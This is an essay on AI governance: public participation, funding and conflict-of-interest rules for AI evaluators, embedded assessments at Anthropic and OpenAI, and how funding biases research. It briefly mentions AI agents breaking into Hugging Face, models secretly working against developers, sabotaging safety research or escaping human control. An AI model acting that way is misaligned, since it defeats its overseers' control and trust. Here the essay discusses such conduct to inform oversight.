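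Himmelreich's objections are convincing against asking the public about everything, but weaker against asking it how much risk to accept, which is a single question that affects everyone. His alternative would also require the field to change, since an institute that privately helps a company write its safety policy bypasses public agencies too.

Part of the dispute is about what "democratizing" means. *Democratising AI*, a GovAI paper, distinguishes wider use of AI from wider control over it. A company that lets anyone download a model gives more people access, but the company alone decided to release it. The public might have preferred to restrict the model if, for example, it could help design toxins.

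Secrecy and speed are better reasons to rely on experts. When AI models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, a public meeting about the details could have helped attackers. Citizens could still decide in advance how long officials may keep such findings secret and who must review them. Deliberation is also slow. A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland first met in November 2025 and published its final report in February 2026. Its members said AI might be developing too fast for politics.

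Many people also know little about the technology. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 residents, 53% of whom said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI. The true share may be higher, because only about a tenth of those invited replied and the organisers suspect that some stayed away because they knew too little. Although 27% of respondents didn't know who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 70% wanted public authorities to regulate its development strictly. People can have a clear view about how much risk to accept without understanding how a model works.

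When Anthropic invited Americans to write rules for a chatbot, it admitted only those who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the company added this requirement because people in early trials were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The requirement made the answers more useful, but it excluded people whom AI may affect even though they don't follow the news about it.

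### What has public participation changed?

The results so far are modest. The clearest are changes to companies' rules for their own chatbots, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one example.

| Exercise | Participants | What they contributed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | One principle, on disability rights, later entered Claude's constitution |
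| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of chatbot answers, with reasons | OpenAI agreed to some changes to its rules |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 residents | 20 policy proposals | Nothing binding |

Anthropic trained one small research model on the public's rules and another on the company's own rules. The two sets shared only about half their ideas. The model trained on the public's rules was less biased on all nine social dimensions Anthropic tested, and people found it just as helpful and harmless.

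However, Anthropic kept only statements that both main groups of opinion supported. It therefore dropped both a proposal to put the common good above individual rights and one to put individual liberty above collective welfare. This is a sensible way to write rules that most people can accept, but it removes the disagreements that make a decision political. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, criticise similar assumptions in a 2023 OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design ways of consulting the public. They say the programme assumed that participation should produce agreement on abstract principles for a single model, and suggest that perhaps technology companies shouldn't run such exercises.

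For its 2025 exercise, OpenAI asked people to rank four answers to each of several sensitive questions. It then compared their choices with those of an AI model applying the company's published rules. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check its final proposals with the participants. The public had some influence over how a chatbot talks, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked the public whether to release a more powerful model.

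The Swiss assembly considered broader political questions. Its organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents, 177 of whom were willing to give up four days, and a weighted lottery picked the 40 members. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the survey, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. The members called for a federal AI office, support for people changing careers, labels for work made by humans, and long-term research funding. A university research centre hosted the assembly, so the request for research funding suits the organisers, but that doesn't show anyone steered the members towards it. The organisers had no power to carry out the proposals.

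Other efforts have mostly led to calls for more consultation. Missions Publiques describes a randomly selected panel that discussed AI over three weekends during Belgium's 2024 EU presidency. Data-Driven Innovation's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a 2026 event in Edinburgh, where 99 people discussed AI policy, led to a recommendation for a citizens' assembly. The Living Library summarises a report with five possible designs for global assemblies. There is less evidence of public demand for such assemblies. A British petition for a national assembly on AI, which needed 10,000 signatures to get a government response, had 85 when it closed in September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*.

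Polls reach more people, but their results conflict. In the Swiss survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, while 50% were that concerned about biased or unfair decisions. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. A politician could use polls to defend either priority. Respondents also don't have to make trade-offs between priorities when they answer.

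A citizens' assembly is likely to have more influence if a government or parliament asks for it. The assembly that Ireland's parliament set up in 2016 recommended easing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. A government could ask citizens how much extra risk of disaster an AI company should be allowed to impose on everyone else by releasing a model. It could let them question experts who disagree with each other, and promise beforehand to explain its reasons publicly if it sets a different limit from the one they recommend.

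## What have organisations done to protect their independence?

Groups that test AI models need clear rules about money, because few readers can repeat a test that depended on a company's cooperation. METR, which looks for dangerous behaviour in new models, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Apollo Research does similar testing, but its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay the market rate, because it thinks evaluators deserve fair pay. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, takes both donations and paid work from AI companies, and lists them on its *Funders* page.

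| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts, shares and personal interests | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses funding, but uses free access to companies' models | No gifts from employees of frontier AI companies | Many of its supporters, and any conflicts it could not resolve |
| Apollo Research | Charges for evaluations, and refuses other grants or investments from the same companies | Anyone with a financial interest in a company sits out its evaluation | The limits on its work at OpenAI |
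| Epoch AI | Accepts paid work | Owns some AI shares | Donations of $70,000 or more, and most contracts of $30,000 or more |
| Coefficient Giving | Main donor has invested in Anthropic | Staff can't trade shares on a restricted list | A grants database, with some large omissions |

METR has tightened its rule on gifts from employees of AI companies. Its founder had written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts stayed below half of its funding. Its donation page, *Why donate?*, now rules out gifts "made by or at the direction of" these employees. The words "at the direction of" extend the rule to donor-advised funds, which many wealthy Americans use for their giving. A charity legally owns the money in such a fund, and the donor recommends where it goes. Anthropic's staff are preparing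 to give away billions, so METR has probably turned down a lot of money.

### Donors who own shares

METR's ban covers employees but not outside shareholders. METR accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn. He was an early investor in Anthropic and led its first large funding round in 2021. Epoch AI, which regularly compares Anthropic's models with rival models, lists $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025 and $646,000 through SFF in 2026.

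It's unclear which way this money would bias anyone. Tallinn profits if Anthropic does well, but he also wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, which could cost the company a great deal. Refusing money from every shareholder would become impractical once Anthropic lists its shares, because many foundations will then own some through ordinary investment funds. An evaluator could instead refuse gifts from anyone who owns more than a small fraction of a company it tests, and publish its other donors' known stakes next to their gifts.

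The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, the field's shared set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, but it seems to allow some conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore write a favourable report about a company while considering an offer to work there.

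Epoch's list is detailed enough for readers to work out how much it depends on one donor. Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million of the $50 million in donations for which Epoch gives an amount, or 96%. But Epoch doesn't publish what OpenAI or Google DeepMind paid for its work, so readers can't do the same calculation for companies. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, arguing that they would gain value in the situations where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a reason to welcome good news for the industry.

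Coefficient bars its staff from trading shares in companies on its restricted list, although a trading ban doesn't by itself make anyone sell shares they already own. Staff can join a grantee's board under certain conditions, but Coefficient encourages them to consider being observers instead. The investment rules have hardly changed since the organisation was called Open Philanthropy, even though it now gives far more money to AI work. Such rules can stop an employee from profiting from a grant, but they can't make Coefficient independent of Moskovitz.

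Grantmakers can also ask staff with a conflict to withdraw from a decision, but someone else must then be able to judge the application. *Request for Feedback*, which set out a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, proposed that relatively few conflicts should block a grant or make a fund member withdraw completely. To compensate, the fund would disclose conflicts when it recommended grants. This lets well-informed people take part in decisions, but rejected applicants may reasonably wonder whether a competitor's friend made the decision.

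### FrontierMath

Disclosure is much less useful if it comes late. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a collection of original maths problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned this support.

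In January 2025 a commenter on LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Its contract had stopped Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

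OpenAI's access to the answers was a bigger problem than its funding. Even a company that never trains on a test can use it to choose between versions of a model, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. Epoch had said it would withhold some problems from OpenAI, which is a better safeguard than a promise because it lets Epoch check the company's score.

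Epoch now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. This covers both the sponsorship and the data access that it failed to disclose in 2024, but sets no deadline for disclosure. If Epoch had promised to tell contributors before they started work, it would have had to reject OpenAI's original terms. Epoch has continued to work with OpenAI, including on an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026.

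### Evaluators inside the companies

Refusing a company's money doesn't make an evaluator independent if it still needs the company's permission to do the work. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

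| Evaluator | Work | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions in categories set beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
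| METR at OpenAI | Looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studying models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |

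OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

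The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible evaluators, but thought it had not kept Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. But he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI for more than $5 billion (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), which, if true, shows that Goodfire doesn't always take OpenAI's money.

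Some of the terms let OpenAI decide what outsiders learn. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to come to its offices, and OpenAI can refuse their requests for more access. Apollo can't publish an employee's claim unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee says that managers ignored a warning, Apollo may therefore be unable to include this in its public report unless a document proves it.

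The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious restriction. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and some of the worst dangers, such as a model sabotaging safety research, could arise at that stage. Transluce will send its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than management will see them. But the public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

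Transluce and Apollo have protected their right to describe these limits. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm an employee's account, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such conditions an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI will find it harder to present a heavily restricted review as evidence that nothing is wrong, although readers still won't have the missing evidence.

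METR's work at Anthropic has already tested how much a company will let an evaluator publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish these unwelcome findings but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers speed up.

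*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also decides whether a piece of information falls into one of the agreed categories. An outside arbitrator could decide instead. METR already uses a simpler safeguard. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

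### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority over Anthropic as Anthropic chooses to allow. METR has itself reported that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

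The November report is some evidence against this, since METR criticised Anthropic despite those friendships, but it doesn't answer the point about authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners who work inside large American banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't tell them to leave. Even with legal power, the New York Federal Reserve's examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised, according to a review it commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis.

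Evaluators also face a political challenge that conflict of interest policies can't resolve. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. An evaluator can sell shares or refuse a donation, but can't easily prove that shared beliefs haven't influenced a judgement. Appointing a second team from a different background would do more to reassure people, especially if both teams examined the same evidence separately.

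### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic says includes partnering with independent auditors or evaluators. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to a government deadline to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to hire their auditors before those standards are settled.

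OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of how it is meeting the accord, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This rule can miss ordinary commercial interests. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it also helps clients adopt Claude and would lose business if a bad safety report put them off.

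Letting companies hire their own auditors has a poor record in other fields. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to pay for outside audits, and the auditors often falsely reported that factories met pollution limits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories responded by polluting less.

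AI companies could pay into a similar fund, with a public body choosing the auditors. That would address the main weakness in Apollo's policy. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, but a company that dislikes its report can hire someone else next time. A central fund would help METR less, because METR already refuses company money. METR needs a right to enter that a company can't withdraw, which probably requires a law. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

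The repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI auditing. Inspectors in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but AI researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature for this reason. She thinks companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that the public shouldn't have to rely on judgements it can't examine. Redactions are therefore more harmful here than in a financial audit, where readers know which accounting rules the auditor applied.

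### What medicine can teach

Medical researchers have had stricter rules for much longer. American scientists with Public Health Service grants must tell their institution about financial interests related to their work, including those of a spouse or dependent children. The threshold for a listed company is $5,000 in payments and shares combined, but any shares in an unlisted company count, as the drug developer Anivive explains in its *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026). If the rule applied to AI evaluators, one whose husband owned a single share in an unlisted AI company would have to report it.

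The institution then decides how to handle the conflict. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* requires researchers to give up some interests, but the university often finds a way for the research to continue. The policy stresses that a conflict doesn't imply wrongdoing, which makes disclosure less embarrassing. AI institutes could copy this approach quite easily, although a small nonprofit might need an outside panel because its reviewer may be a close friend of the person with the conflict.

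There is less reason to be confident that disclosure changes how people judge research. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal. Reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures before judging a paper rated it about the same as reviewers who did not. They may have concluded that the conflicts didn't matter, or they may not have known how much to adjust their opinion.

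Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with the help of an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing made some allowance for the bias, but not enough. Advising on the value of coins is very different from writing a safety report, and evaluators have reputations to protect, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a funding statement solves the problem of bias.

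Making researchers commit to a plan in advance may work better, because they can't then quietly switch to a main outcome that looks more favourable. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) studied large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After that year researchers publicly registered their trials, including the main outcome they would measure, and only 2 of 25 found a significant benefit. Other things also changed, and better existing treatments may have made improvements harder to find.

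AI evaluators could publish their planned tests, and the results that would count as failures, before they start work at a company. Readers could then see whether an evaluator had dropped a test, no matter who paid for it. Some details would have to stay secret so that nobody could train a model to pass. Publishing the plans would not address how evaluators choose which dangers to test for, which is where an evaluator's main donor may have the most influence. A second donor would help if it wanted different questions answered, but not if it relied on the same advisers as the first.

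## Do facts about funders and staff show whether the field's conclusions are right?

Conflict of interest rules can make bias less likely, but neither they nor a list of the claimant's donors can show whether a particular claim about AI is true. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a belief merely by how it originated. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) uses smoking bans as an example. Nazi Germany had one, and the tobacco industry publicized this when Western countries considered their own much later. The history was irrelevant, because the evidence that smoking is harmful would be just as strong if the Nazis had never existed.

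The same is true of AI governance research. If an institute publishes a calculation and readers can check every step and input, they don't need to know who paid for it to judge whether it is right.

### When the source matters

Few readers can check every step of an argument. A minister who hears that an AI model could help terrorists make a virus usually has to take a specialist's word for it, so the specialist's reliability is most of the evidence. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on a web forum, makes this point with the chess computer Deep Blue. We trust Deep Blue's moves because we know how it searches for them, even though we can't repeat the search ourselves.

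Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that a belief from a reliable process is probably true, but it doesn't follow that one from an unreliable process is probably false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is still right about half the time. To infer that a belief is false, someone would have to show that the process behind it is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

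If a critic proves that a researcher fears AI only because everyone on a certain web forum does, the researcher's fear is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Readers should then believe what they would have believed without it.

### What a biased report is worth

Suppose a minister thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and can't check the evidence herself. She asks a neutral expert, who reports danger for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Given 100 models of each kind, the expert would report danger for 80 dangerous models and 20 safe ones, so a warning should raise the minister's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 80%.

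Another expert is inclined to see danger, perhaps because his colleagues and donors all do. He reports it for 95% of dangerous models and 70% of safe ones. For 100 models of each kind, he would give 165 warnings and be right 95 times, so a warning from him should raise her estimate to only about 58%.

But if he reports no danger, she should give his report more weight than the same report from the neutral expert. He would clear 30 safe models and 5 dangerous ones, so the odds that a model he clears is safe are 6 to 1. The neutral expert would clear 80 safe models and 20 dangerous ones, which gives odds of 4 to 1.

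| Who reports | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 80% | 20% |
| Expert inclined to see danger | 58% | 14% |
| An expert who is equally likely to be either | 66% | 19% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since officials rarely know how biased their advisers are.

The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more often the expert warns about dangerous models than about safe ones. The neutral expert warns about dangerous models four times as often, and the inclined one only about 1.4 times as often. Bias can make a warning almost worthless, but a warning would be evidence of safety only if the expert warned about safe models more often than dangerous ones, which would take something much stranger than bias. Five warnings from inclined experts would together be slightly stronger evidence than one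 from a neutral expert, provided the experts' errors were independent.

The same reasoning applies to the charge that the field goes easy on AI companies. Praise for Anthropic from an evaluator with friends there should count for less than praise from a stranger, and criticism should count for more.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI governance researchers. A critic who lists an institute's donors is in effect claiming that its rate of false alarms, or of missed dangers, is high, but the list alone doesn't show how high. Medical researchers have better evidence on this question.

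### Funding effects in other sciences

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of the other studies had favourable results, about 76% of the company-sponsored ones would.

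Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this as low quality. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. There was too little evidence on side effects to tell whether the two groups of studies differed.

The usual checks for bad methods did not explain the gap. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A reader checking for the standard flaws would have missed the bias. Some of the gap might not be bias, since companies may pay for large trials only when a drug has already done well in small ones. But Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results.

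Researchers can also bias a study through choices that each look reasonable. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares how Meta's researchers and their collaborators tested for good and bad effects of its platforms. In a study of well-being, Meta counted a benefit as statistically significant if its P-value was below 0.1. In a study of the 2020 American election, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Trump, with a P-value of 0.015. The researchers then corrected for the number of things they had tested, which raised the P-value to 0.076, and reported no significant effect. The same result would have counted as significant under the rule for well-being. The stricter rule is better, so the problem is that Meta didn't apply it in the well-being study too.

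Funding can also affect what people study. One review gathered 36 studies of how companies influence research agendas in different fields. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour questions about things they can sell. Seven drew on internal company documents that described strategies for shifting whole fields towards topics that helped the companies' legal and policy positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who generally knew that sponsors could affect their priorities.

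Funding doesn't always affect which topics researchers study, or at least the effect can't always be detected. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) found no significant difference in topics between studies funded by the food industry and other studies. Few of the studies disclosed industry money, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a tactic they call "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for sound research into some other cause of the harm its product does. Coca-Cola, for example, funded work on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Critics might say that research on extinction does the same for AI companies, but the comparison is imperfect because exercise research moves the blame from soft drinks to the people who drink them, while research on AI catastrophe keeps the blame on AI,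 though on a future model instead of one already on sale.

### How honest researchers can add up to a biased field

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, used a computer model to study how true findings can mislead. In their model, scientists choose between two treatments. The old one works half the time and the new one slightly more often, but the scientists don't know this. Each scientist keeps testing whichever treatment looks better, shares the results and updates their beliefs. Policymakers do no research and start out doubtful about the new treatment. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and shows policymakers only the genuine results that happen to favour the old treatment.

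In many runs, the scientists correctly settled on the new treatment while the policymakers became almost certain that the old one was better. Nobody had faked or hidden a result. The propagandist did best when studies were small, because small studies produce more misleading results by chance. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to fool.

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled a different strategy, which they called "industrial selection". Scientists already differ in their methods and interests, so a company can fund those whose methods tend to give results it likes, without asking for anything in return. The money lets them run bigger studies, publish more and train more students, who carry on with the same methods.

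Weatherall and colleagues describe Holman and Bruner's main example, a class of heart drugs. Company-funded researchers judged the drugs by whether they reduced irregular heartbeats, and found that they worked very well. Other researchers counted deaths, and later found that the drugs made patients substantially more likely to die. The company-funded researchers could all have been honest and their measurements correct.

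The same thing could happen in policy research. Imagine 20 research groups, ten that favour licences for advanced AI and ten that oppose them. Each group publishes two papers a year. A foundation then gives the ten supporters enough money to publish six papers each. Officials will see 60 papers for licences and 20 against, although the groups are still evenly divided. If larger groups also train more students, and the students mostly agree with their teachers, the next generation of researchers really will favour licences by three to one.

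### Does this apply to philanthropy?

The medical figures, including the 1.34 ratio, don't apply directly to AI governance papers. A drug company earns money when a trial favours its product, while a foundation has nothing to sell, although Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic complicates this for Coefficient Giving. Lundh and colleagues also compared companies with all other sponsors, which would include charitable foundations, so their review can't show how much foundations bias research.

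Selection applies much better, because it requires only a funder with opinions and a choice of whom to support. Coefficient, which finds most of its grantees itself, has both. Policy researchers also have more freedom than doctors to choose what counts as success. One institute might judge a rule by whether it reduces the risk of catastrophe, and another by whether it protects people's jobs. A funder that supports only the first institute can change the apparent balance of evidence without influencing any report.

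Selection can also improve a field. A funder that supports astronomers and turns down astrologers improves the balance of published opinion. If Coefficient has good judgement, its grantees may be right more often than a random group of researchers. Still, when its grantees agree that catastrophic risk deserves priority, their many reports are weaker evidence than they seem, since that belief helped determine who got the grants.

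### Diversity and open criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino proposed a way to judge a field that doesn't require anyone in it to be neutral. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that individuals can't see all their own assumptions, so objectivity has to come from a community in which people with different assumptions criticise one another. In her account, a community is more objective the better it meets four conditions:

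- It has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Its members sometimes change their beliefs in response.
- Critics and defenders share at least some standards for settling an argument.
- Qualified people get a hearing because of their arguments, and wealth or power doesn't decide whose views count.

The AI governance field meets the first condition reasonably well and the second at least partly, since its members publish criticism of one another and its leaders' priorities have shifted. It does worse on the fourth, because a few funders strongly influence who can afford to take part. On Longino's account, concentrated funding could therefore be a problem even if every grantee is honest.

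One objection is that dishonest people can exploit a rule that welcomes dissent. Tobacco companies prolonged doubt about the harms of smoking for years by paying for criticism of the evidence. Weatherall and colleagues modelled a "fair" journalist who always reports one result from each side. In the model, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist chose results at random. Longino could reply that the tobacco companies broke her second condition, because they didn't change their position when the evidence went against them. That seems right, but an official may need years to notice that a critic never changes position.

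Supporters of standpoint theory, such as the philosopher Sandra Harding, make a stronger claim about diversity. They argue that people with less power can come to notice things about society that more powerful people overlook. Most of them say this insight takes reflection, often with others in the same position.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) tested the related prediction that researchers from marginalised groups would have different priorities. They asked thousands of AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. About 8% of the women mentioned bias, compared with 4% of the men.

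This supports the idea that people's position affects what they notice, but it doesn't show who is right about how serious bias is. In another large survey, women generally expected less extreme effects from AI, good or bad, than men did. Anyone who thinks women have better insight into AI in general would have to count that as evidence that catastrophe is less likely.

A narrower version of standpoint theory is more convincing. People often know a lot about harms they have experienced, so someone who has wrongly lost benefits can tell researchers things about fraud-detection software that its designers don't know. But nobody has comparable experience of a machine that has permanently escaped human control.

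### Which conclusions can outsiders check?

A researcher's background matters least for claims about how a model behaves. If an evaluator reports that a public model helped testers break into computers, another team can run the same test, which other teams usually can't do with unreleased models. Once several teams with different funders get the same result, the first evaluator's donors give little reason to doubt it. They could still have influenced which behaviour the evaluator chose to test and how alarming it made the result sound.

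Forecasts are harder to check, although people can score short-term ones fairly soon. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI and two other groups, compared survey predictions with what happened that year. The survey was partly meant to track a scenario in which AI automates AI research, AI abilities surge and humanity faces a range of dangers. Waiting to see whether such a scenario ends in disaster isn't an option, but people can check its early steps, such as whether AI is speeding up research. A forecaster who gets these steps right deserves more trust about the next few years, but that record is much weaker evidence about whether governments would respond in time or whether humanity would survive.

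Policy recommendations are the hardest to check because they combine facts, forecasts and values. Someone who recommends licences for advanced AI may rely on a test of what models can do, a guess about how companies will respond, and a belief that preventing a rare disaster is worth slower progress. Other researchers can check the test and, eventually, the guess, but no measurement can settle the value judgement. Readers therefore have more reason to ask who made the recommendation and whether they consulted people with other values.

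The evidence about funders and staff is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt the field's priorities and recommendations than to doubt the result of a published test that other people have repeated.

### What do AI researchers outside the field think?

Fear of AI catastrophe does not seem to come only from one network of friends and donors, because other AI researchers do not mostly dismiss it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey asked in three ways how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%. About 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research.

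O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 and reached a very different conclusion. Only 3.4% of those who named their biggest worry mentioned existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by one of the team, calls this a "clear corrective" to media hype.

The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation. The question about the biggest worry also makes every single problem look minor:

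| Biggest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

If the 3.4% figure shows that researchers don't care about extinction, then the 4.5% figure shows that they hardly care about bias. The categories may also make existential risk look smaller, because worries about losing control of AI were counted separately. Still, the figures show that catastrophe doesn't dominate AI researchers' concerns as it does the priorities of some safety funders.

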